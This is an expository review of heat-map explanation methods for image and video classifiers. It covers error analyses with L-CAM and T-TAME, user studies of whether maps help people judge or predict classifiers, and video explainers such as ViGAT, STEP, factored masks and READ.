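People usually look at an explanation map to learn something about the classifier, such as why it made a mistake or whether to trust its next answer. The L-CAM and T-TAME papers use their own maps to explain particular errors. User studies measure how well people who had no part in developing a method perform when given its maps.

### VGG-16's mistakes

Gkartzonika and colleagues used L-CAM to examine ImageNet photographs that VGG-16 had misclassified. They compared each photograph's maps for the labelled and predicted classes, and sorted the errors into three groups.

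In the first group, VGG-16 confused classes that resemble each other, such as "schooner" and "yawl", or "miniature poodle" and "toy poodle". The maps for the two labels are similar, so Gkartzonika and colleagues conclude that the classifier uses the same regions for both. Such a map shows that the evidence was on the dog, but not why VGG-16 called it a toy poodle. L-CAM also trains each class's weights only on photographs that VGG-16 assigns to that class, so training doesn't reward L-CAM for separating two breeds.

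The second group contains photographs that show two ImageNet classes but have only one label, such as one of a warplane on an aircraft carrier. In these photographs, the two maps usually mark different regions. The classifier may have correctly identified one object but been counted wrong because the photograph is labeled with the other. These cases are convincing because anyone can see both objects. They also show that L-CAM's maps don't just highlight the foreground.

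The errors in the third group come from context. In photographs labelled "rugby ball", the maps mostly highlight the players and the field. In those labelled "sunglass", they highlight the glasses and the face around them. Gkartzonika and colleagues conclude that VGG-16 has learned something closer to "rugby game" and "human face wearing sunglasses", and that it has learned "soup bowl" as a bowl with food in it.

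Besides the maps, Gkartzonika and colleagues looked at VGG-16's errors. The model misclassified two photographs of rugby balls with no match in view. It labelled empty soup bowls "tray" or "face powder", and sunglasses without a visible face "shoe shop" or "loudspeaker". The researchers also looked through the training photographs for "soup bowl" and found that most of the bowls were full.

This makes it likely that context matters, but the paper shows only a few selected photographs and doesn't report how often VGG-16 fails with and without the context. Photographs without the usual context also tend to differ in other ways. A ball on its own may appear in close-up or from an odd angle, and a photograph that VGG-16 labels "shoe shop" may really look like a shop.

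In a 2023 interview about TAME, Ntrougkas and colleagues described a classifier they had trained to recognise sunglasses, but which had learned the concept of a person wearing them. This may be the same finding as the L-CAM example, which is very similar, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### From a suspicion to a test

To test such a reading, an experimenter has to change the suspected cue and leave everything else as it was. For the rugby ball, one could swap the ball in a match photograph for a football, and also paste both balls into a photograph of a kitchen. The classifier's confidence in "rugby ball" might then look like this (the figures are invented):

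| | Match | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Rugby ball | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Football | 0.80 | 0.01 |

In this example the match adds at least 0.75 to the confidence and the rugby ball at most 0.14, so the classifier has learned "rugby game". If the rugby ball in the kitchen scored 0.85, the match would not be necessary, however bright the players were in the map. Swapping the ball leaves no hole in the picture, as blacking it out would. The test needs many photographs. It also needs some swaps in regions that the map leaves dark, to show how much any edit disturbs the classifier.

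Soup bowls are easier to test, since one can photograph the same bowl from the same spot before and after filling it. Another option is to add empty bowls to the training set, much as Selvaraju and colleagues changed the training data for doctors and nurses. Gkartzonika and colleagues report neither kind of test, so their three findings about context are well supported but unconfirmed.

### The predicted class and the runner-up

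Ntrougkas and colleagues used T-TAME to compare maps for two classes on the same photograph. All three of their classifiers recognised a spoonbill, a pink wading bird. The second-ranked class was "flamingo" for VGG-16 and ResNet-50 but "banana" for ViT-B-16. The researchers infer that the two convolutional networks rely on general features such as colour, shape and background, and that the transformer uses a different strategy. This inference is weak because the transformer's confidence in "banana" was close to zero, and the order of classes at that level may mean very little. It also rests mostly on the predictions, which are available without a map.

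For a photograph of an Ibizan Podenco and a collie, the convolutional networks' maps for each breed mark mainly the dog of that breed. The transformer's maps highlight both dogs and differ only in intensity. Ntrougkas and colleagues take this as a sign that the transformer interprets the image as a whole. But T-TAME's maps for this transformer are generally bright over large areas, which may come from the training loss. Replacing the collie with a bush would help to decide between the two explanations. If confidence in "Ibizan Podenco" stayed the same, the transformer probably wasn't using the collie for that answer.

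The maps have also been used to explain two errors. All three classifiers answered "timber wolf" for a photograph labelled "dingo", and the animal evidently is a timber wolf. The maps show that the classifiers used sensible parts of the picture, but the wrong label was discovered by looking at the photograph. In the other case, VGG-16 mistook a lighthouse for a sundial, and its map for "sundial" is brightest on the roof, which looks a bit like one. However, ViT-B-16 classified the photograph correctly and its map also favours the roof, though it spreads further and includes the fence. A bright roof therefore can't explain VGG-16's mistake by itself.

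### Judging whether an answer is right

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Two of the four methods they tested, Grad-CAM and BagNet, produce heat maps. BagNet is a classifier with a built-in map. It adds up the evidence for each class from small regions of the image and predicts the class with the highest total.

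In the first task, participants saw one prediction with its map and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the second, they saw one map for each of four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the class they thought was correct and the class they thought the classifier had predicted. Guessing would give 25% on each choice. The photographs came from ImageNet and from a collection of bird species that few laypeople can tell apart. All figures are percentages.

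| What participants did | Classifier was | Grad-CAM, birds | BagNet, birds | Grad-CAM, ImageNet | BagNet, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed the prediction | Right | 72.4 | 75.6 | 70.8 | 66.0 |
| Believed the prediction | Wrong | 67.2 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 64.4 |
| Found the correct class | Right | 71.2 | 45.6 | 51.2 | 38.4 |
| Found the correct class | Wrong | 26.4 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| Found the predicted class | Right | 69.2 | 50.4 | 48.0 | 46.8 |
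| Found the predicted class | Wrong | 53.6 | 30.0 | 35.6 | 34.0 |

Participants who saw Grad-CAM explanations for bird images believed wrong predictions almost as often as right ones. If the classifier were right 80% of the time overall, it would be right on 81% of the predictions these participants believed, so their approval would add almost no information about whether a prediction was right.

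When the classifier misidentified a bird, participants using Grad-CAM maps picked out its prediction 53.6% of the time, but the true species only 26.4% of the time. The maps evidently contain information about what the classifier chose, but they don't reveal that the choice was wrong.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high rates of belief to confirmation bias. That may be right, but they had no group that judged predictions without maps, so we can't tell how much of the belief came from the maps. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) also criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague concepts on a fine-grained scale. This objection matters less for the multiple-choice questions.

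Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, included a group without maps. They asked 320 laypeople to accept or reject a ResNet-34's predictions. Everyone saw the photograph, the predicted class and the classifier's confidence, and most also saw one kind of explanation. One group saw a heat map from a network that finds the most striking object in a picture without using the classifier. Another saw a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the classifier's confidence high. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class most similar to the image.

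| Added to the confidence score | Correct decisions, ImageNet (%) | Correct decisions, dog breeds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44 | 61.71 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58 | 60.56 |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85 | 56.67 |
| Striking-object map | 72.06 | 61.67 |
| Three similar photographs | 76.08 | 57.20 |

The test was hard because the classifier was wrong on two thirds of the images. A third of the images had been altered almost invisibly to fool it. On ImageNet, the differences between the three heat maps were not statistically significant, but people did better with the similar photographs than with Grad-CAM or the striking-object map. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with extremal perturbation or the similar photographs than with the confidence score alone.

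Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary ImageNet photographs, weighting easy and hard cases by how often they occur. An automatic rule that accepted every answer with a confidence of at least 0.55 was correct 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.79%, and people with heat maps did 6 to 8 points better than the automatic rule. These heat maps included the one that ignores the classifier, so at least some of the benefit must come from something other than information about the classifier, perhaps from drawing people's eyes to the object.

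On ordinary photographs of dogs, people with heat maps did worse than the automatic rule, which was right 81.14% of the time. Expertise in machine learning didn't obviously help. Five researchers using Grad-CAM on ImageNet averaged 68.00%, and six using similar photographs averaged 76.67%, though eleven people are too few for a firm conclusion.

These two studies give little support to using heat maps to catch individual wrong answers. The maps helped with everyday objects, which people can label without help, but not with dog breeds, which are harder for them to check.

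### Predicting the classifier

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether maps help people learn to predict a classifier's answer, right or wrong. In each of three sessions, its 1,150 participants studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions, with or without maps, and then predicted its answers for seven new photographs. The new photographs were shown without maps so that a map's shape couldn't give away the answer.

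In the first of three tasks, the classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves from two plant families that can't be told apart by shape alone. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The scores below are the accuracy of participants who saw maps divided by the accuracy of the group without maps, so 1 means no benefit.

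| Map seen while learning | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

In the last husky session, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps predicted the classifier's output correctly 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. This is the best evidence in these studies that heat maps can teach people something true about a classifier. A map that ignored the classifier gave no such benefit, although Nguyen and colleagues found that this kind of map helped in their study. The results differ because their participants judged whether a label was correct, which depends on the photograph, so any map that points to the object may help, while predicting the classifier's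 mistakes requires knowledge of the classifier.

None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that maps show people where to look but not what to look for. If a classifier relies on the ears, a bright patch there doesn't show whether their length or colour mattered. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. L-CAM's nearly identical maps for the two poodles have the same limitation.

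### Useful maps and faithful maps

A user study doesn't test faithfulness, because a map can be useful without being faithful, or the reverse. The striking-object map is the clearest example of a useful map that isn't faithful. It contains no information about the classifier, yet it improved people's decisions on ordinary ImageNet photographs. An unfaithful map of this kind can also make people more confident in a wrong answer, because it highlights what they expected.

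BagNet is an example of the second. Its maps are exact in that each map's values add up to the score for its class, so the map for the predicted class always has the highest total. When the classifier was wrong about a bird, participants picked out that map only 30.0% of the time, hardly better than guessing. People can't add up the values in a heat map by eye, and the maps for the leading classes look much alike.

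Colin and colleagues' task comes closest to measuring faithfulness because it scores people against the classifier's answers. But a method that always highlighted the background would have done well on the huskies, whatever the classifier used. Colin and colleagues also found a weak and possibly negative relationship between usefulness and deletion scores. This doesn't show that faithful maps are less useful, since deletion is a doubtful measure of faithfulness and each task included only six methods.

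None of these studies tested L-CAM, T-TAME, P-TAME or a transformer's attention maps. A trained explainer's maps may be easier to read than SmoothGrad's, but they too show only where to look, so they would probably not help much with the foxes.

### Cues that nobody has named

In the husky task, the cue was easy to see once a map highlighted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as relying on a cue if adding the cue to other images switched its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time.

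Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Only some had been told about possible false cues. For faulty classifiers, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps, whether or not people knew about the cues. The maps may have made people a little more hesitant, but the median fell only to the midpoint of the scale. Only the group that knew about the cues and used TCAV had a median of 2. TCAV measures how strongly a classifier depends on a concept that the user names.

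The maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues assumed that the correct map for a classifier that relies on the tag would mark only the tag, and used SSIM to measure how similar other maps were to that one. On dog photographs with the tag, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it, so someone looking for false cues would have suspected both classifiers. This is another reason not to accept the rugby and sunglasses findings on the maps alone, especially as researchers seldom publish suspicions that turned out to be unfounded.

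*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It proposes a way to score any kind of explainer on how well it detects unknown cues, and argues that some post hoc explanations may be effective at this. However, even if the maps contain information about these cues, people still have to notice it.

When someone already suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue, such as a tag in the image, Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking images that contain the cue and making maps for the class it is supposed to favour. A map can highlight the tag even when the classifier ignores it, so one should then remove the tag and run the classifier again.

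## Explaining video classifiers

A video classifier can use what a frame contains, which frames occur in the clip, or how things move from one frame to the next. If it labels a clip "put down plate", it may have recognised the plate and inferred the action from that, or it may have detected the hand moving down. *Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses this example to explain why the difference matters. A classifier that relies on the plate fails when a hand covers it, and one that relies on the downward movement fails when someone lowers a different object, even though both can have the same accuracy on a test set.

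A single heat map over the clip mixes these kinds of evidence. If it highlights the plate in the fifth frame, the classifier may have needed the plate, that moment, or the change in the plate's position since the fourth frame. Playing the clip backwards can test, without a heat map, whether the classifier uses the direction of movement. Reversal keeps every frame but reverses every movement, so if the answer stays the same, the classifier probably wasn't using direction.

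### Objects and frames as a graph

*ViGAT* (Gkalelis, Daskalakis and Mezaris, 2022) presents a classifier whose own attention weights rank the objects and frames of a video. The paper applies it to ActivityNet, a collection of videos in 200 classes. Most of the videos are five to ten minutes long.

1. ViGAT samples 120 frames at even intervals. An object detector picks out the 50 objects in each frame that it is most confident about.
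2. A frozen vision transformer turns each whole frame, and each detected object, into a list of 768 numbers.
3. In the object branch, a graph block combines the 50 objects of each frame into a summary, and another combines the 120 summaries. In the frame branch, a graph block combines the 120 whole frames directly.
4. A final layer computes the class scores from the outputs of both branches.

A graph block treats its inputs as the nodes of a graph. Two learned matrices turn each node's numbers into two new lists, and the dot product of one node's list with another's gives a score e_kl for how strongly node k draws on node l. The block squares the scores and divides each by the total of its row:

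a_kl = e_kl² / (e_k1² + e_k2² + … + e_kN²)

These values form the adjacency matrix. It resembles a table of self-attention weights, but with squaring instead of the softmax, so a score of −2 counts as much as a score of 2. A node's importance is the sum of its column, which is the total weight it receives from all nodes.

Suppose a rugby video has three frames: a title card, a scrum and a kick. The scores are invented.

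| Frame that draws | On title card | On scrum | On kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title card | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Scrum | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Kick | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The squares in the top row are 0, 9 and 1, so the weights are 0, 0.9 and 0.1. The other rows work the same way.

| Frame that draws | On title card | On scrum | On kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title card | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Scrum | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Kick | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
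| **Column sum** | **0** | **1.6** | **1.4** |

The scrum comes out as the most important frame. In a block with one layer and no other processing, this would be exactly right, because the block averages its nodes at the end and the average would contain 1.6 parts scrum to 1.4 parts kick. But ViGAT's blocks apply the matrix in two successive layers. After the second layer the totals are 1.02 for the scrum and 1.98 for the kick, because much of what the other frames take from the scrum is information that the scrum had taken from the kick. Multiplying the matrices, as attention rollout does, would get the order right here. A block with one layer would also make the column sums more exact, and on ActivityNet it would cost nothing, since Gkalelis and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 88.12% with one layer and 88.11% with two. (Mean average precision summarises how well the scores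 rank the right videos for each class.)

Like rollout maps, the column sums are the same for every class and ignore what information each node passes on.

Going by its printed equations, ViGAT also can't use movement between frames. The vision transformer processes each frame alone, the graph blocks receive no information about frame order, and averaging the nodes discards any order, so shuffling the 120 frames would leave the class scores unchanged. A ranking of frames is therefore the right kind of explanation for this classifier, but it doesn't show how to explain one that responds to motion.

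#### Testing the ranking

Gkalelis and colleagues ranked frames by the mean of their column sums in the two branches. They ran ViGAT on only the top 1 to 20 frames and measured Average Drop and Increase in Confidence. With a single frame, column sums beat a version of Grad-CAM for graph networks by about 25 percentage points on Average Drop and 9 on Increase in Confidence. The Grad-CAM version was hardly better than random selection in these tests. It did much better than random when they removed the top frames instead, so its frames affected the classifier's output without being sufficient to produce it.

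This test needs no filler like the black patches that disturb image classifiers, because a graph block accepts any number of frames. But a single frame is an unusual input for a network trained on 120-frame inputs. The adjacency matrix for the frames shrinks to a single 1, so the attention weights that selected the frame don't affect its score.

Only examples support the object rankings. ViGAT classified a video of someone removing ice from a car as "shoveling snow". The top-ranked frame showed the right activity, but its top-ranked objects included "person" and "snow", and the detector had not found the car. Gkalelis and colleagues consider this a convincing explanation of the error, but it can't be the full explanation, because the frame branch received the entire picture, including the car. Running ViGAT again with a box drawn around the car would show how much the missing detection mattered.

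#### Fewer frames

Detecting objects in all 120 frames is expensive. Gkalelis, Daskalakis and Mezaris (2023), in *Gated-ViGAT*, keep the trained ViGAT and run its object branch only on selected frames. The selection starts with the frame that has the largest column sum. It then multiplies every other frame's importance by its dissimilarity to the chosen frame,

α = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

after rescaling both to run from 0 to 1, and picks the frame with the highest product. The procedure repeats until a small gate network decides that there are enough frames. On ActivityNet, this took about 20 frames per video and reduced the computation from 137.4 to 24.8 trillion operations, while mean average precision fell only from 88.1% to 87.5%.

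Gated-ViGAT presents the selected frames as its explanation. They give a better overview of the video than the frames with the highest column sums, which often look alike. But if the classifier relies equally on two similar frames of a scrum, the selection keeps one and probably skips the other. The frame branch still processes all 120 frames, so unselected frames can also affect the classification.

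Gkalelis and colleagues tested the selection by recognition performance and not by Average Drop. The figures are mean average precision on ActivityNet, in percent.

| Frames used and how selected | 10 frames | 20 frames | 30 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both branches, random | 83.0 | 85.5 | 86.5 |
| Both branches, column sums | 84.9 | 86.1 | 86.9 |
| Object branch only, random | 85.4 | 86.6 | 86.9 |
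| Object branch only, column sums | 86.6 | 87.1 | 87.5 |
| Object branch only, column sums and dissimilarity | 86.7 | 87.3 | 87.6 |

The rows where neither branch receives the unselected frames are the better test of an explanation. In these rows, ten frames chosen by column sums beat ten random ones by 1.9 points, but with 30 frames the gap is only 0.4 points. Long videos are so repetitive that almost any ten frames are nearly sufficient, so a sufficiency test can't easily distinguish a good ranking from a bad one. Adding dissimilarity gains at most 0.2 points.

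### Attention over space and time

*Interpretable Spatio-temporal Attention for Video Action Recognition* (Meng, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) combines spatial and temporal attention in one classifier. A ResNet extracts feature maps from each of 25 frames. Three convolutional layers compute a spatial mask for each frame, with values between 0 and 1, and the network multiplies the frame's features by this mask. A mask value of 0 removes a region's features entirely, whereas the Attention Branch Network keeps them because it multiplies by 1 + M, where M is the mask. A recurrent network then takes a weighted sum of the frames' masked features at each of 25 steps, and the frame weights serve as the temporal explanation.

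The loss adds penalties for ragged spatial masks and for mask values near 0.5. For three neighbouring frames it also adds

max(0, w₁w₃ − w₂²)

which favours a single peak in time. Weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 cost 0.15, while 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 cost nothing. Meng and colleagues justify this by observing that a clip usually shows one activity, with irrelevant frames before or after it. The penalty makes the timeline easier to read, but it also discourages the classifier from relying on two separate moments, such as the run-up and the landing of a jump. The map may be faithful to the resulting classifier and still show nothing about how an unconstrained one would recognise a jump.

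The frame weights don't fully show how much each frame contributes to the answer. The recurrent network starts from the unweighted average of all masked frames, so a frame with a weight of 0 is still part of its input.

There is also an oddity in the printed formula. The weight of frame i at step t is a softmax over sums of the form A_t + B_i, where A_t depends on the network's memory and B_i on the frame. A_t is the same for every frame, so it cancels:

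e^(A_t + B_i) / Σ e^(A_t + B_j) = e^(B_i) / Σ e^(B_j)

If the trained model follows this formula, the weights are the same at every step, so the recurrent network receives the same blend of frames 25 times and, like ViGAT, can't use the order of the frames.

Meng and colleagues tested the attention by measuring how well it locates actions in space and time, which training on class labels alone doesn't teach directly. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a classifier may recognise diving from the swimming pool before anybody jumps.

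### Masks optimized for each clip

STEP (Li and colleagues, 2021) explains a frozen video classifier by searching for a mask over the video. As Vasu and colleagues describe it, the mask has a value for every region of every frame, and STEP blurs the video where the mask is low. An optimiser adjusts the mask to preserve the prediction within a limit on the mask's area, and a smoothness term favours regions that are connected across neighbouring frames. The search starts from scratch for each clip.

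STEP's area term penalizes a mask for being smaller than the budget as well as larger. For a mask of four cells with a budget of two, the term sorts the mask's values and compares them with 1, 1, 0 and 0. A mask with a single 1 differs in one place and gets a penalty of 1/4, even if that cell is all the classifier needs. Vasu and colleagues penalize only the excess, so this mask gets no penalty, while a mask with three 1s still gets 1/4.

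STEP's mask can't distinguish a region that matters for its appearance from one that matters for its movement. Vasu and colleagues therefore optimize two masks together. The appearance mask has a value for every region of each of eight frames, and the motion mask has one value per frame. They apply the masks as follows:

1. Blur each frame heavily wherever the appearance mask is low.
2. Keep the frames whose motion value is above 0.5.
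3. Replace every other frame with a copy of the nearest kept frame, including its blur.

In a clip that the classifier labelled "pour water", the motion mask kept frames 3 and 6, counting from 0. With the nearest-frame rule, the classifier receives frames 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6, 6, 6. The hand, the tap and the pot are still visible, but the only movement left is one jump, from frame 3 to frame 6.

The classifiers for the kitchen videos output a noun and a verb separately. The loss is

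−log p(noun) − log p(verb) + area + smoothness + separation

where each of the last three terms has its own weight. The separation term averages M_a × (1 − M_m) over the clip, where M_a is the appearance mask and M_m the motion mask. It penalizes bright regions on discarded frames, which the classifier never receives. The search takes 500 steps and 11.7 seconds per clip, about as long as STEP, or roughly 2 seconds per clip when it processes eight clips at once.

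### What the tests of the factored masks found

Vasu and colleagues tested 9,385 clips from EPIC-Kitchens-55, 400 from EGTEA Gaze+ and 200 from Something-Something V2. The first two datasets contain kitchen videos filmed from the cook's viewpoint. Something-Something V2 has 174 classes, such as "pushing something from left to right", with no separate nouns and verbs. Vasu and colleagues compared their masks with those of STEP and extremal perturbation, which each search for a single mask, and with a single-mask version of their own method. They also gave the two older methods a motion mask.

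Their test evaluates the appearance and motion masks separately. The first part sharpens or blurs regions in the order the appearance mask ranks them and records the classifier's confidence in the noun. The second part unfreezes or freezes frames in the order the motion mask ranks them and records confidence in the verb. Something-Something has a single class for each video, so both parts record confidence in that class. The table gives the results for TSM, a video classifier built on ResNet-50.

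| Dataset | Method | Insertion, appearance | Insertion, motion | Deletion, appearance | Deletion, motion | Pixels kept (%) | Frames kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Extremal perturbation | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 61.5 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | STEP | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 70.2 | 89.8 |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Single mask | 0.59 | – | 0.22 | – | 21.1 | – |
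| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Factored masks | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 10.3 | 24.5 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Extremal perturbation | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | STEP | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 60.6 | 81.8 |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Single mask | 0.81 | – | 0.43 | – | 20.2 | – |
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Factored masks | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 12.4 | 37.9 |
| Something-Something V2 | Extremal perturbation | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 52.0 | 64.4 |
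| Something-Something V2 | STEP | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.44 | 79.3 | 86.7 |
| Something-Something V2 | Single mask | 0.39 | – | 0.18 | – | 51.1 | – |
| Something-Something V2 | Factored masks | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 22.8 | 22.1 |

The factored masks have the best deletion score in five of six comparisons and the best insertion score in none. The large gaps in motion deletion are the strongest result. On EGTEA Gaze+, freezing the frames the factored mask ranks highest lowers average confidence in the verb to 0.25, compared with 0.79 when STEP's ranking is used.

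The masks are less sparse than the pixel counts suggest. On EPIC-Kitchens-55 they mark 10.3% of all pixels and keep 24.5% of the frames. If the marked pixels all lie on kept frames, they cover about 42% of each. Copies of the kept frames replace the discarded ones, so about 42% of every frame the classifier receives is then sharp. That is less than with STEP, but much more than a seventh of STEP's share. On Something-Something, the share of pixels is larger than the share of frames, so some marked pixels must lie on discarded frames despite the separation term.

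#### Why deletion and insertion disagree

Vasu and colleagues argue that insertion favours larger masks. Their masks consist almost entirely of zeros and ones, so after insertion has revealed all the ones of a small mask, it reveals the remaining pixels in arbitrary order. With a larger mask, it still has useful pixels to reveal first. They support this with a proof under idealised assumptions and an experiment on artificial masks, in which a set share of each mask came from the pixels with the strongest gradients and the rest were random. When the share was 90%, enlarging the mask from 5% to 60% of the clip raised insertion from 0.314 to 0.505, while deletion only improved from 0.242 to 0.218.

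This confirms that mask size affects insertion much more than deletion. The advantage of larger masks may still be justified, because those in the experiment also contained many more of the pixels with strong gradients. With a share of only 10%, the same enlargement raised insertion much less, from 0.282 to 0.328. Insertion therefore seems to increase with extra evidence as well as with size, and it is fair for a small mask that leaves out useful evidence to score somewhat lower.

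Deletion scores can also be misleadingly good if the masks destroy the prediction before the test begins. The motion test starts from a clip already blurred by the appearance mask, and the appearance test starts from one in which the discarded frames are frozen, so confidence can be low throughout. Vasu and colleagues saw this on Something-Something when they made the separation term very weak. Motion deletion fell to 0.026, but motion insertion was only 0.042 because the motion mask had collapsed. They conclude that a low deletion score isn't evidence of a good explanation by itself, although they treat deletion as their main measure.

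The main result on Something-Something may partly have the same problem. Keeping only the frames selected by the motion mask preserved TSM's prediction in 13% of clips, compared with 98% on EPIC-Kitchens-55. The Something-Something masks therefore select frames whose removal hurts the classifier's performance, but usually too few to preserve its prediction.

Vasu and colleagues also removed the highlighted part and counted how often the prediction changed. The motion masks did best on all three datasets with TSM, changing the prediction in 62% of clips on EPIC-Kitchens-55, compared with 21% for STEP. They conclude the same for appearance, but their results contradict this. On EPIC-Kitchens-55, removing the highlighted regions changed the prediction in 44% of clips for the factored masks and 87% for STEP with a motion mask. STEP's masks remove far more of the picture, so its higher rate doesn't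 show that it marks better regions.

#### Where and when are not fully separate

The noun prediction is meant to shape the appearance mask, and the verb prediction the motion mask. But both masks affect the clip that the classifier receives, so each prediction influences both masks. Vasu and colleagues measured this influence on 200 EGTEA Gaze+ clips at the end of the optimisation. For each mask, they divided the gradient from the unintended prediction by the gradient from the intended one, so a ratio of 0 would mean full separation. The median ratio was 0.85 for the appearance mask and 1.23 for the motion mask, which means that in more than half the clips, the noun prediction had a stronger influence on the motion mask than the verb prediction did.

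For example, if a plate is visible only in frame 6, the motion mask may keep that frame because it helps predict the noun. A user who takes the mask to show when the movement happened would then be wrong.

Vasu and colleagues accept that the gradients don't separate cleanly and call the separation an empirical outcome. In an experiment on 50 clips, they replaced the two predictions in the loss with one blended confidence. Appearance deletion worsened from 0.128 to 0.152 and motion deletion from 0.234 to 0.285, so keeping the predictions separate helps. They suggest blocking the unintended gradients in future work. The ratios may also overstate the problem, because a verb that the masks already preserve well has almost no gradient left at the end of the optimisation. Measuring the ratios throughout would be more informative.

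The separation is weaker still on Something-Something, where there is no verb to guide the motion mask. Vasu and colleagues add a loss term that rewards the mask for matching the amount of visible movement in each frame. The mask's correlation with movement was 0.37 with this term and −0.21 without it. A user might conclude from the mask trained with the term that the classifier attends to movement, when the preference for movement came from the added term. Vasu and colleagues respond that the mask doesn't simply copy the movement and that the term makes the kept frames more sufficient. The term improved motion insertion from 0.186 to 0.334 but worsened deletion from 0.096 to 0.152.

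#### Frozen frames as unusual inputs

Freezing part of a clip makes it stand still and then jump, which is unlike ordinary video. If the classifier's confidence in "put down" then falls, the reason may be the missing movement, or it may be that the frozen hand looks like someone holding a plate. Blurring part of a frame creates a similar ambiguity, because confidence may fall due to the missing detail or the unusual look of the blur.

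Vasu and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. Black or average frames look even less like the training data, shuffled frames create movements that never happened, and blended frames contain ghost images. Copying the nearest frame at least keeps every picture realistic. This is a good reason to prefer their filler, but it doesn't show that the classifier handles frozen clips normally. One could check this by freezing clips of actions with hardly any movement, which should barely change the classifier's confidence.

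Their most interesting finding also depends on how the classifier treats frozen clips. For the verb "wash", the motion mask kept an average of 0.8 of the eight frames, while the classifier was about 90% confident. The classifier may be using a shortcut, recognising washing by the sink and the running water. But there were only five such clips, and an average of 0.8 means that at least one had no kept frames. By the printed formula, each frame of a clip with no kept frames becomes a copy of some other frame, which may leave part of the movement in place. Vasu and colleagues present the shortcut as a hypothesis and propose the right test, which is to freeze the whole clip to its most important frame and check whether the classifier still predicts "wash".

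### Reading a state-space model

VideoMamba, a video classifier, uses neither convolution over time nor self-attention to connect distant frames. It is a state-space model, which reads the tokens of a video one after another and updates a memory of fixed size. At each step it fades the old memory and adds something from the new token:

new memory = a × old memory + b × token

*READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty et al., 2026) calculates how much each token contributed to the final memory. Suppose a is always 0.5, b is always 1, and three tokens have the values 4, 2 and 1. The final memory is 0.25 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3, so each token contributed 1. READ does this calculation with the actual values of a and b from a single run of the classifier. It then estimates how much each contribution raised the score of the chosen class and adds up the estimates over all layers.

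READ divides the memory exactly, but its map is still approximate. It treats a layer's output as if the later layers passed it on unchanged. It also treats a and b as fixed, although VideoMamba computes them from the tokens. A token that erases everything before it from the memory can therefore have a large effect on the answer but receive a low score in the map.

The scan that READ explains runs backwards through the video, so the classifier processes the first frame last, when its contribution has had the least time to fade. To offset this, READ divides each frame's total by the square root of how much could have reached the classifier from that position, whatever the frame contained. This correction makes sense for someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another. But if VideoMamba really does rely too much on first frames, the correction partly hides a bias that a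 faithful timeline should show.

Trędowicz and colleagues tested READ on Something-Something V2, Kinetics-400 and COIN, a collection of instructional videos. They compared it with gradient methods, with relevance propagation for the same kind of model, and with two maps that ignore the video, one random and one that always marks the centre. They report that READ is competitive on faithfulness and localisation with methods that need much more computation. The centre map is a useful control, since a method that can't beat it may only have learned that subjects tend to be near the centre of the frame. Each value in READ's timeline is the average of its spatial map for that frame, so the timeline doesn't separate appearance from movement.

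### What a trained video explainer would need

ViGAT uses its built-in attention, and STEP, the factored masks and READ use searches and calculations, so none of them involves a trained explainer. A video version of T-TAME would train a module once on a frozen video classifier and then produce maps for new clips in a single run. TSM would be a convenient first classifier. It processes each frame with a ResNet-50 and exchanges some features between neighbouring frames, so T-TAME's existing module could output a 28 × 28 map for every frame with few changes.

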